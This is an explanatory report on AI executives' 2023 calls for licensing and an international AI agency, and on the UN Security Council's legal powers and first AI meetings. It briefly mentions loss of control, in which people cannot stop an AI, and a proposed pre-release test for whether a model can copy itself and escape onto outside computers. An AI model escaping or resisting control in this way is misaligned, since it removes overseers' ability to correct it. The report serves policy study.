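# AI company chiefs' calls for international regulation, and the UN Security Council's record on AI

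## What the Security Council can do, and what makes a rule binding

Since 2023, the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have asked governments to regulate them. In September 2026, two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, made the case in person to the United Nations Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council had by then been discussing AI for three years. Its decisions can oblige every UN member state to act, and in 2001 and 2004 it used that power to require states to change their laws.

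Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of the gravest fears about these systems is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A lab can respond with a voluntary commitment, a public promise that it can generally drop without breaking any law. A binding rule creates a legal duty and can be a law, a treaty or a Security Council decision. Licensing, which company chiefs were requesting in 2023, is a binding rule that requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain models.

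### Fifteen members and five vetoes

Under the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty, the Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. A procedural decision, such as whether to hold a particular meeting, needs any nine votes. Under Article 27, every other decision needs nine votes including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This gives each permanent member a veto, because a draft fails if any one of them votes against it.

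In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. China and Russia abstained in November 2025 on a US-written resolution about Gaza, and it passed. The United States blocked two other drafts on Gaza that year by voting against them, although all fourteen other members supported them. Both cases come from Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025), a bulletin from an independent organisation that tracks the Council.

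The presidency passes to a different member each month. The president plans the month's programme, chairs the meetings and usually picks one or two themes to promote, at what diplomats call signature events. A subject like AI can therefore reach the Council without a war or crisis. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), South Korea planned a high-level briefing on AI as the signature event of its presidency that month. To get the Council to adopt something on the chosen theme, the president still needs the same votes as any other member would.

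### Kinds of meeting

The Council does most of its public business in briefings. A UN Security Council (2024) document on Malta's presidency in April 2024 lists 29 public meetings, of which 22 were briefings and two were open debates. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), a compilation of its working methods, says that in a briefing, invited speakers present and Council members may then respond. In an open debate, any other UN member can also ask to speak, so open debates can run to dozens of speeches. The Council's rules of procedure let it invite people who represent no government, so a company executive can address it.

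Two further formats exist largely because members could not always agree to hold a formal meeting. In March 1992 a Croatian priest wanted to tell the Council about the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador and that month's president, found no formal way to arrange this, so he invited the members to meet the priest in the delegates' lounge. This led to the Arria-formula meeting. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2020) explains that one or more members can call such a meeting without full consensus, other members may stay away, and there is usually no official record or outcome. Even so, a December 2018 meeting on people with disabilities in armed conflict was the first step towards a resolution the following June.

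The informal interactive dialogue dates from February 2009, when delegations from the African Union and the Arab League came to New York to discuss the International Criminal Court's case against Sudan's president and some Council members opposed a formal session. The Council's president chairs these dialogues, which are held off the record in a room other than the Council chamber, and the participants are mostly senior officials. Security Council Report's *Informal Interactive Dialogue* notes that the dialogues have no outcomes of their own, though a press statement may follow. The Council held one on AI on 2 September 2026, three weeks before Altman and Amodei spoke.

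### What the Council can adopt

The Council issues three kinds of text, which differ in legal force. The strongest is the resolution, which members adopt by vote and which can create legal duties. A presidential statement, which all fifteen members agree on and the president reads out, is a formal Council document but not a binding decision. A press statement also needs the agreement of all fifteen members, but it is not a formal Council document. Many meetings end without any text.

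Presidential and press statements are weaker than resolutions but not necessarily easier to get, because any one of the fifteen members can block them, while a resolution can pass with six elected members voting against it. The Council has also been agreeing on fewer texts of every kind. Security Council Report counts 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and only about 61 per cent of them were unanimous. The Council adopted eight presidential statements that year, compared with an average of 22 a year between 2011 and 2020. Its members issued 34 press statements, compared with an average of nearly 88 a year between 2013 and 2022. A meeting on AI that produces no text is therefore not unusual for the Council in recent years.

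### Where the legal force comes from

Under Article 25 of the Charter, UN members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A resolution therefore binds them only where it contains a decision, and much of a typical resolution does not. Diplomats look closely at the verb that opens each paragraph, because "decides" signals a duty, while "calls upon" is normally an appeal.

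The Council's strongest powers are its enforcement powers under Chapter VII of the Charter. To use them, it must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the members judge what counts as one. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the application of Article 39 to AI as underdeveloped. Once the Council has made the finding, it can recommend a course of action or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic ties. Article 42 allows military action if the Council considers those measures inadequate.

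The Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and a government could plausibly argue that regulating its own companies is such a matter. But the same paragraph makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

The General Assembly has no comparable power. It may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, but it can generally only make recommendations to governments. Under the Charter, it must refer any question of peace and security that requires action to the Council. Its decisions are binding on the running of the UN itself, including the budget and each member's share of the costs. The Assembly can therefore set up and fund a panel of scientists to study AI, but it cannot require any government to license a frontier lab.

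### Rules for every state: resolutions 1373 and 1540

For most of its history the Council used its binding powers on particular crises. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, points out that even its more inventive work in the 1990s, such as founding war-crimes tribunals and administering territories, was tied to specific conflicts. But Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required all states to cut off the financing of terrorism, whether or not they had any part in a conflict. Duijzentkunst (2008), in *Interpretation of legislative Security Council resolutions*, calls such resolutions legislative because their duties are general and have no limit in space or time.

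Resolution 1540, of April 2004, applied the same technique to a technology. Existing treaties dealt mainly with what states did with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and several governments worried that terrorists or traffickers would exploit the gap. President George W. Bush asked for a resolution in September 2003. According to the magazine Arms Control Today, the US government spent almost three months on a first draft, three more persuading the other permanent members and a final month on the elected ones. US officials wanted the vote in April, while Germany held the Council presidency, because Pakistan would take over in May.

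The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* opens with a finding that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security, and it invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Its central duty, in the second paragraph, is that every state must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, moving or using such weapons. These laws must also cover attempts, complicity and financing. The third paragraph requires states to control the weapons and related materials domestically through accounting, physical protection, border policing, and export controls with criminal or civil penalties. The resolution defines a non-state actor as any individual or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, which is broad enough to include a company.

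Nobody on the Council voted against this, but many governments disliked the method. *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, a United Nations press account of an open debate six days before the vote, reports that Pakistan asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation to member states. South Africa said it was unjust and unsustainable for the Council to enact global laws that would make each state change its legal system. France replied that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own penalties and practical measures. Britain added that the draft did not authorise enforcement against anyone, and that enforcement would need a new decision. Spain, a sponsor of the draft, agreed with the critics that the Council was legislating for the whole international community, and argued that it should therefore act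 by consensus.

In *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, Nambiar (2004) objected that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not envisage. He warned that India would not accept outside norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty. Pakistan voted for the resolution after three rounds of revision. But according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), its ambassador insisted that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", and that only the five paragraphs beginning with "decides" created obligations under Chapter VII. The ambassador also pointed out that the Council cannot enforce disarmament obligations against the five members that have both nuclear weapons and vetoes, a problem that is harder to fix by redrafting.

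Lawyers still disagree about what to call this power. Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects the idea that the Council is a legislature but accepts that these resolutions are binding. Wang also finds that the Council has largely avoided adopting more of them over the past decade, having learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540.

### How well the duty works

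Resolution 1540 created a committee of all fifteen Council members to monitor how states implemented it, and called upon states to send the committee a first report within six months. The Council initially gave the committee a two-year mandate, but has extended it several times, and it now runs until the end of November 2032. The committee periodically reviews implementation, visits countries that invite it, and matches states that need help with states and organisations that offer it.

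In October 2025 the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025) announced that 185 member states had reported and eight still had not, more than two decades after the deadline. The committee had written to the eight again that September, offering assistance. Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for failing to report, and its request for reports uses "calls upon" rather than "decides".

A report is also weak evidence of compliance, since a state can file one without changing its laws. Export controls are a better test because the resolution requires them. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, says that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control legislation. The Council can impose a duty on 193 states in a single vote, but it depends on those states to carry it out. The newsletter also describes persistent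 gaps in capacity, especially in developing countries, and unfilled posts among the committee's experts. In March 2026 the United States had to deliver the committee's annual briefing as that month's Council president, because the members had not yet agreed who would chair the Council's committees.

### How a Council decision reaches a company

The Charter requires member states to carry out Council decisions. Resolution 1540 therefore obliges governments to pass and enforce laws, and separately calls upon them to inform industry of its obligations under those laws. It gives no orders to manufacturers or shipping firms. Even when the Council puts a person or firm on a sanctions list, national authorities have to freeze the money or stop the shipment.

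Representatives of the logistics company DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, US and European Union sanctions lists, and that it discloses possible violations to regulators under national law. Council rules matter to DHL largely because customs officers and prosecutors can enforce them.

The Security Council could in principle find that frontier AI poses a threat to the peace and require every state to license the development of certain models. OpenAI and Anthropic would be legally required to obtain a licence only once the United States had put that decision into American law.

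## May to July 2023: company chiefs ask for licences and an international agency

The company chiefs took their case to national lawmakers before taking it to the UN. On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. By the end of July, Altman had proposed an international agency to inspect the most powerful systems, Dario Amodei had asked the same subcommittee to make safety tests compulsory, and the heads of three frontier labs had signed a warning about human extinction.

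### Altman asks for a licensing agency

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose if it were up to them. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a check on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

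Altman was more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold. Registration is weaker than licensing because it only requires developers to notify the government that a model exists.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to define what such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of compute, the computing power that goes into a model, though lawmakers would have to change it as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would work under lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was for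 systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks. He did not want licences for the models that existed at the time.

Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, instead argued for regulating particular uses of AI through existing authorities, and at first told the senators that the country did not need a new agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, was closer to Altman's position. He asked for a cabinet-level agency and a safety review like the US Food and Drug Administration's.

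An open letter that spring had called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Altman did not want a pause. He answered that what mattered was the audits and standards a model has to pass before training, and that a calendar date was the wrong test.

### An inspectorate, a warning and compulsory tests

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the idea beyond the United States in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post about future systems far more capable than AGI. They suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a project that existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. The cap is an early form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in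 capability so that safety work can keep up.

The post is better known for proposing something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed a model. The three founders expected to need such an agency "eventually". Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries could follow. The founders wanted no licences or audits for anything below the threshold, because they thought existing systems posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies.

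On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed it, while Meta's leaders did not. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The statement contains no policy request, which probably made it easier to sign. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. That would not explain well why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed it, since neither was selling a chatbot.

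Amodei's testimony on 25 July, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), was more specific about the danger and concentrated on risks two or three years away. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. They found that models could already supply some of the steps that an attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from the trend and saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of these steps within two to three years. He gave the findings only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders had little way to judge the extrapolation.

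Amodei asked first for security along the whole AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, which thieves could copy. He also wanted developers to test new models at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. Anthropic and six other companies had voluntarily promised the White House such testing four days earlier, but Amodei wanted a law that covered all models and set a standard they had to pass. He proposed that an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, oversee the process, and he asked for research money because the science of testing AI was "in its infancy".

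Amodei's testimony called for a rule that would keep a model off the market until it passed a test. This is close to a licensing requirement, though the testimony does not mention licences. He acknowledged that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

### Why a company would ask for rules

Amodei himself raised the point that a lab that believes its technology is dangerous could stop building it. He answered in part that if the United States gave the technology up, it would hand the power to adversaries. OpenAI's founders argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is growing. Altman told the senators that an agency could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else" would move ahead.

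All three answers describe a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. In a simple example with invented payoffs, two companies each choose either to slow down and do more safety work or to race ahead.

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A slows** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
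| **Company A races** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. A therefore gets two more points by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if they both slowed down.

A promise to slow down doesn't change the payoffs, so each company still gains by breaking it. Suppose a regulator takes three points from any company that races. Against a slow rival, racing now yields 5, less than the 6 from slowing down. Against a fast rival, it yields minus 1, less than the 0 from slowing down. Both companies therefore slow down and get 6 each. So a company can sincerely want a rule that restricts it, provided the rule also restricts its rival.

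But the regulator has to catch enough offenders. If it catches half of them, the expected penalty is 1.5 points, less than the two points a company gains by racing, so both companies go back to racing.

The result also depends on how much a company gains by racing alone. If racing alone earned only 5, perhaps because a reckless release would damage the whole industry, neither company would want to race against a rival it trusted to slow down. Each would slow down if it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Promises that outsiders could check might then be enough, without penalties. So the case for binding rules over voluntary commitments depends partly on whether labs race from temptation or from distrust of each other. The executives' testimony does not show which. Rivals who agree to slow down together can also look like a cartel, an objection that came up again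 in 2026.

A national law changes the payoffs only for companies within its reach. The table looks much the same if the United States and China replace the two companies. Each government might prefer that both restrain their labs, but fear restraining its own while the other's carried on. No regulator has authority over both governments to impose the penalty. The Security Council comes closest, but both countries have a veto there.

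Altman and Amodei both thought the United States could move first. Altman believed the chip supply chain and US power over the companies could let Washington set standards that other countries would have to work with. Amodei argued that securing the supply chain would give the country enough "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies. A large lead makes it easier to slow down alone, but a country that cannot buy the chips has a strong reason to make its own, and the policy may not encourage it to cooperate.

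A weakness of the whole argument is that it relies on the companies' own account of how they value racing and mutual restraint. A lab that put little value on mutual restraint could make the same argument to justify racing. OpenAI was still using the argument in June 2026. In a document that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company said it expected AI-accelerated research to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations".

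### How far the IAEA comparison holds

Altman told the senators that a call for global oversight sounded naive but had a precedent in the IAEA. Governments founded that agency through its own statute, which took effect in 1957, so its authority comes from the states that joined and not from a Security Council decision. It inspects states under agreements they sign with it, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign one covering all their nuclear material. These states declare what they hold, and inspectors check the declarations against records, measurements, seals and cameras.

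The agency cannot punish anyone, but its board can report a state to the Security Council. The board reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December.

Governments could set up an AI agency in the same way, with its own treaty, inspections by agreement and the Council as a last resort. Deciding whom to inspect would be harder. The IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which are also the Council's five permanent members, accept inspections voluntarily and choose which facilities to offer. An AI agency on those terms could miss the most advanced labs, since the United States and China would be free to leave them out. OpenAI also wanted the agency it proposed to restrict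 the deployment of models, whereas the IAEA cannot decide whether a country may switch on a reactor. Quartz noted at the time that an AI regulator could face difficulties similar to the IAEA's.

Inspectors also need something they can measure. The IAEA tracks plutonium and enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure does not shrink every year. For AI, OpenAI's founders suggested tracking compute and energy use. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Altman mentioned the limited number of competitive chips.

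Such a count would miss improvements in algorithms, as Amodei's testimony helps to show. He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Together, these rates imply that power was growing about 6- to 20-fold a year. An inspector who tracked only hardware would see growth of about 3- to 10-fold.

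The gap widens with time. If algorithms double in efficiency every year, a model that takes 1,000 units of compute today will take 500 next year and 125 in three years. A threshold fixed at 1,000 units would soon miss the models it was meant to cover, so the agency would have to keep lowering it. Each cut would bring in more developers, including some of the small ones Altman wanted to exempt.

Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, because the same hardware can train a frontier model or run ordinary online services. Once a model exists, a thief can copy it without owning a data centre. Instead of fissile material, an agency would probably have to track advanced chips, large training runs and the security of finished models, and then test what those models can do. The tests are the least developed part, and Amodei conceded that it was hard to discover everything a model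 might do wrong without releasing it widely.

Hassabis preferred to build up to an inspectorate in stages. In a Guardian interview that October, reported by Milmo (2023) in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, he proposed starting with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. He would later like to see an AI safety equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and perhaps "one day" a body like the IAEA to audit systems. According to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023), he added that none of these analogies was "directly applicable". International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then running the start-up Inflection AI, had also backed an IPCC-like body,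 together with the former Google executive Eric Schmidt.

A scientific panel is much easier for governments to accept, since it needs no inspectors or threshold. It also doesn't penalise anyone who races. Its reports might still help if they persuaded governments that racing was worth less than they had thought.

### The regulatory capture objection

Senators had doubts about licensing from the first hearing. Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. This is called regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules for their own benefit.

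It can happen without bribery or bad faith. A company has far more at stake in the details of a rule than any member of the public, so it lobbies on every draft while most people never hear of the rule. The company also knows more about its products than the officials do. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Officials then come to depend on the companies for information, and even for a definition of what counts as safe.

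The resulting rules tend to be ones that the big firms can already meet. A large company can easily afford an audit that could bankrupt a start-up, so even a sensible requirement can protect established companies. Licensing adds to the danger because the agency decides who may enter the market at all. Marcus told the senators that the public might get only the appearance of regulation, with burdensome rules that kept small companies out and changed nothing else.

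In reply, Altman told Senator Peter Welch that regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and he warned against rules that only a large company could handle. The threshold he proposed would exempt smaller developers, and independent auditors would give the public a check on both the companies and the agency.

The threshold protects small firms that stay small. It does less for a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier, which would face the full cost of a licence just as it became a serious rival. Altman expected that only a few companies would have the resources to train frontier models anyway. He saw some benefit in having fewer of them to watch, but also danger. Critics of regulatory capture would add that a few companies can lobby a regulator more easily than many can.

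Licensing had support from academics as well as from companies that stood to gain from it. At the July hearing, according to Hendrix's second *Transcript* (2023), Bengio called for licences for people and organisations, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported licensing, a national agency and an international coordinating body. Their support makes it harder to dismiss licensing as a commercial scheme, but it does not answer Hawley's point about what happens to agencies once they exist.

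Hawley preferred to let people who had been harmed sue the companies. Courts are harder for an industry to capture than a specialist agency. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and suing afterwards would do little to help if the harm were the large-scale biological attack that Amodei described.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

By June 2023 there was some evidence of how one lab behaved when lawmakers were drafting an actual rule. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed that OpenAI had pressed to weaken significant parts of the European Union's draft AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in the world at that point. It used documents that TIME magazine had obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules.

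Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent a seven-page paper that September. OpenAI was worried about the draft's "high risk" category, which carried strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. It opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that could pass for human work. It also asked for exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review, and for freedom to make quick safety updates without a lengthy official assessment first.

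The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 contained neither the amendment nor earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It placed a shorter list of duties on the makers of powerful general-purpose models, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, complained that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

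OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, and that the draft had since changed a great deal. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so it is unclear from the documents how much OpenAI's paper mattered. Most of the lobbying came before Altman's public appeals. But he still criticised the Act in May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning.

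The lobbying and the public appeals can be reconciled. In both, OpenAI wanted light rules for the products it was already selling, and in 2023 it added a request for strict rules on more powerful systems that did not yet exist. That position is coherent if the gravest risks lie in the future. It also spares the company any burden from the strict rules until later.

The Act still included duties for general-purpose models when the EU adopted it in 2024. OpenAI now publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* under the code of practice that accompanies the law. The framework summarizes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks.

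## July 2023 to December 2024: the Security Council's first two meetings on AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the Security Council in New York on 18 July 2023 at its first formal meeting on AI, a week before his fellow co-founder Dario Amodei testified in Washington. At the second meeting, on 19 December 2024, the speaker from industry was Yann LeCun of Meta, who disagreed with Clark about both the dangers and the remedy. The Council adopted no text at either meeting. In the 17 months between them, some members held an informal meeting on disinformation, and the Council agreed on a presidential statement about science.

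### Why Britain called the first meeting

Britain held the Council's presidency in July 2023 and was already campaigning on AI. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the government had published a white paper on regulating AI in March, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced in June that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, said in PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that Britain wanted "a serious discussion" of the opportunities and risks.

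Before a signature event, the president usually circulates a concept note to guide the speakers. Britain's note, in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023), listed ways AI could help the UN, such as monitoring ceasefires in real time and forecasting where people will flee. It also listed risks, ranging from disinformation and cyberattacks to the design of weapons of mass destruction, and mentioned warnings from leading experts that more general systems, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity.

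In its note, Britain suggested a modest role for the Council. Members could give experts a platform, affirm that international cooperation mattered, and take account of AI in the Council's existing mandates and resolutions. Britain did not propose a resolution, a statement or a second meeting, so the lack of a text at the end of the meeting does not mean that negotiations had failed.

### Guterres asks for a new UN body

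The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first and made many proposals, according to the verbatim record of the Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

The largest proposal was a new UN entity to help govern AI. Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for such a body and named three models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (which sets technical standards) and the IPCC. These have very different powers, so the comparison left open how much power the new body would have. Guterres said it should "establish and administer" monitoring and governance mechanisms that countries had agreed on, which is more than the IPCC does. As a first step, he was setting up an advisory board to report on the options by the end of the year.

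He also said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world and leave very little trace. The last point counts against the IAEA model.

Guterres previewed more requests from a forthcoming policy brief. He wanted states to write national AI strategies, negotiate norms for military AI, and agree on a framework for the use of AI in counter-terrorism. He also wanted a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. He separately urged states to agree that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons.

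He addressed almost all of this to governments in general. He asked the Council to "exercise leadership" and show the way towards common measures on transparency, accountability and oversight, but did not ask it to vote on anything.

### Clark on leaving AI to companies

Clark told the Council that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". He argued that companies would probably continue to decide how the technology developed because they had the computers, data and money to build powerful systems. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and make development a shared effort, so that a few firms competing in the market did not dictate it.

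Clark saw danger in both the misuse and the unpredictability of AI, since a system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon, and subtle problems could appear only after a system's release. He compared AI developers to people who build engines without understanding combustion. He thought the small number of companies involved made matters worse.

Clark also asked the members to think of AI as a kind of labour that anyone with enough money can buy and that gets cheaper and more capable over time. A company that can sell a substitute for human workers gains political influence as well as revenue. Governments then face the questions of which artificial experts companies may create and who may use them.

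Clark proposed testing frontier AI systems. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing them for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without these, governments could not write rules that held developers to account, and companies kept an information advantage over the officials dealing with them. He warned that if governments did not invest in testing, regulatory capture could compromise global security. US senators had raised the same worry about licensing two months earlier.

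Clark asked governments to start by learning how to measure AI systems. He did not ask for licences, as Altman had in May, or for compulsory tests, as Amodei would the following week. Nor did he ask for an international agency or a Council decision. His request was sensible, because a safety rule is hard to enforce without a reliable test. It was also easier for a company to make, since governments would do most of the initial work.

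The third briefer, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that existing systems processed information without understanding it, so people should never trust them to make decisions in place of humans. He also said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that it might take decades to find a way to give a superintelligence reasons to protect people.

Zeng made the most concrete proposal for the Council itself, suggesting that it consider a working group on AI for peace and security, in which experts could study the problems and advise members. None of the fifteen members took up the idea in the speeches that followed.

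### Doubts about the forum

Jeffrey DeLaurentis, speaking for the United States, emphasised voluntary measures. He mentioned guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, President Biden's meeting with AI companies that May, and a political declaration on military AI that Washington wanted other countries to endorse. He welcomed further Council discussions, including on "when and how to take action" if governments or non-state actors misused AI to undermine peace. He did not say what the action might be. He also said no state should use AI to censor or repress people.

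China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and wanted people to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also said that leading technology companies should avoid developing technologies that could have serious negative consequences. But he wanted each country to be free to govern AI in a way that suited its own conditions. He accused unnamed developed countries of forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological progress, probably a reference to US export controls on advanced chips. He saw a limited role for the Council, which could study how AI affected conflicts and use the technology to improve the UN's tools for peace.

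Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI. He said the choice of the Council chamber "was not obvious to us" and that Britain had given no concrete arguments linking AI to international peace and security. He argued that experts first had to establish what the risks were, which would probably take years, and that specialised UN groups were already discussing autonomous weapons and digital security. Russia also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, whereas Guterres had just welcomed calls for a new UN entity.

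The dispute concerned the Council's power to act as well as the choice of forum. The Council's enforcement powers depend on a finding under Article 39, and Polyanskiy denied that anyone had shown a general link between AI and threats to the peace. Russia could also veto an Article 39 finding.

His evidence was weaker than his legal position. He had asked an AI system whether AI threatened international peace. He told the Council that the system agreed with Russia, but the answer he had read out listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as possible threats.

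Like Clark, though, Polyanskiy wanted governments to do more. He complained that private companies had developed digital technologies while governments lagged behind in regulating them, and said this had to change. But he insisted on national sovereignty, while Clark wanted governments to act together.

Brazil and Ghana also had doubts about the Council as a forum for AI. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, then argued that it was premature to treat a mostly civilian technology primarily as a security matter. He thought the General Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana's representative said that work on AI principles should not be "the preserve of the Security Council", since the wider membership had an equal stake in the outcome.

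Others wanted more from the Council. Malta said the Council must push for strong AI governance, and Switzerland said it should monitor AI and the threats it might pose. Ecuador called for a binding international framework, while Mozambique favoured a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. The meeting ended after a little over two hours without adopting a text or agreeing on a next step.

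### December 2023: an informal meeting on disinformation

On 19 December 2023, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on the narrower question of how AI affects hate speech and disinformation. Both countries had raised the problem in July and were about to leave the Council.

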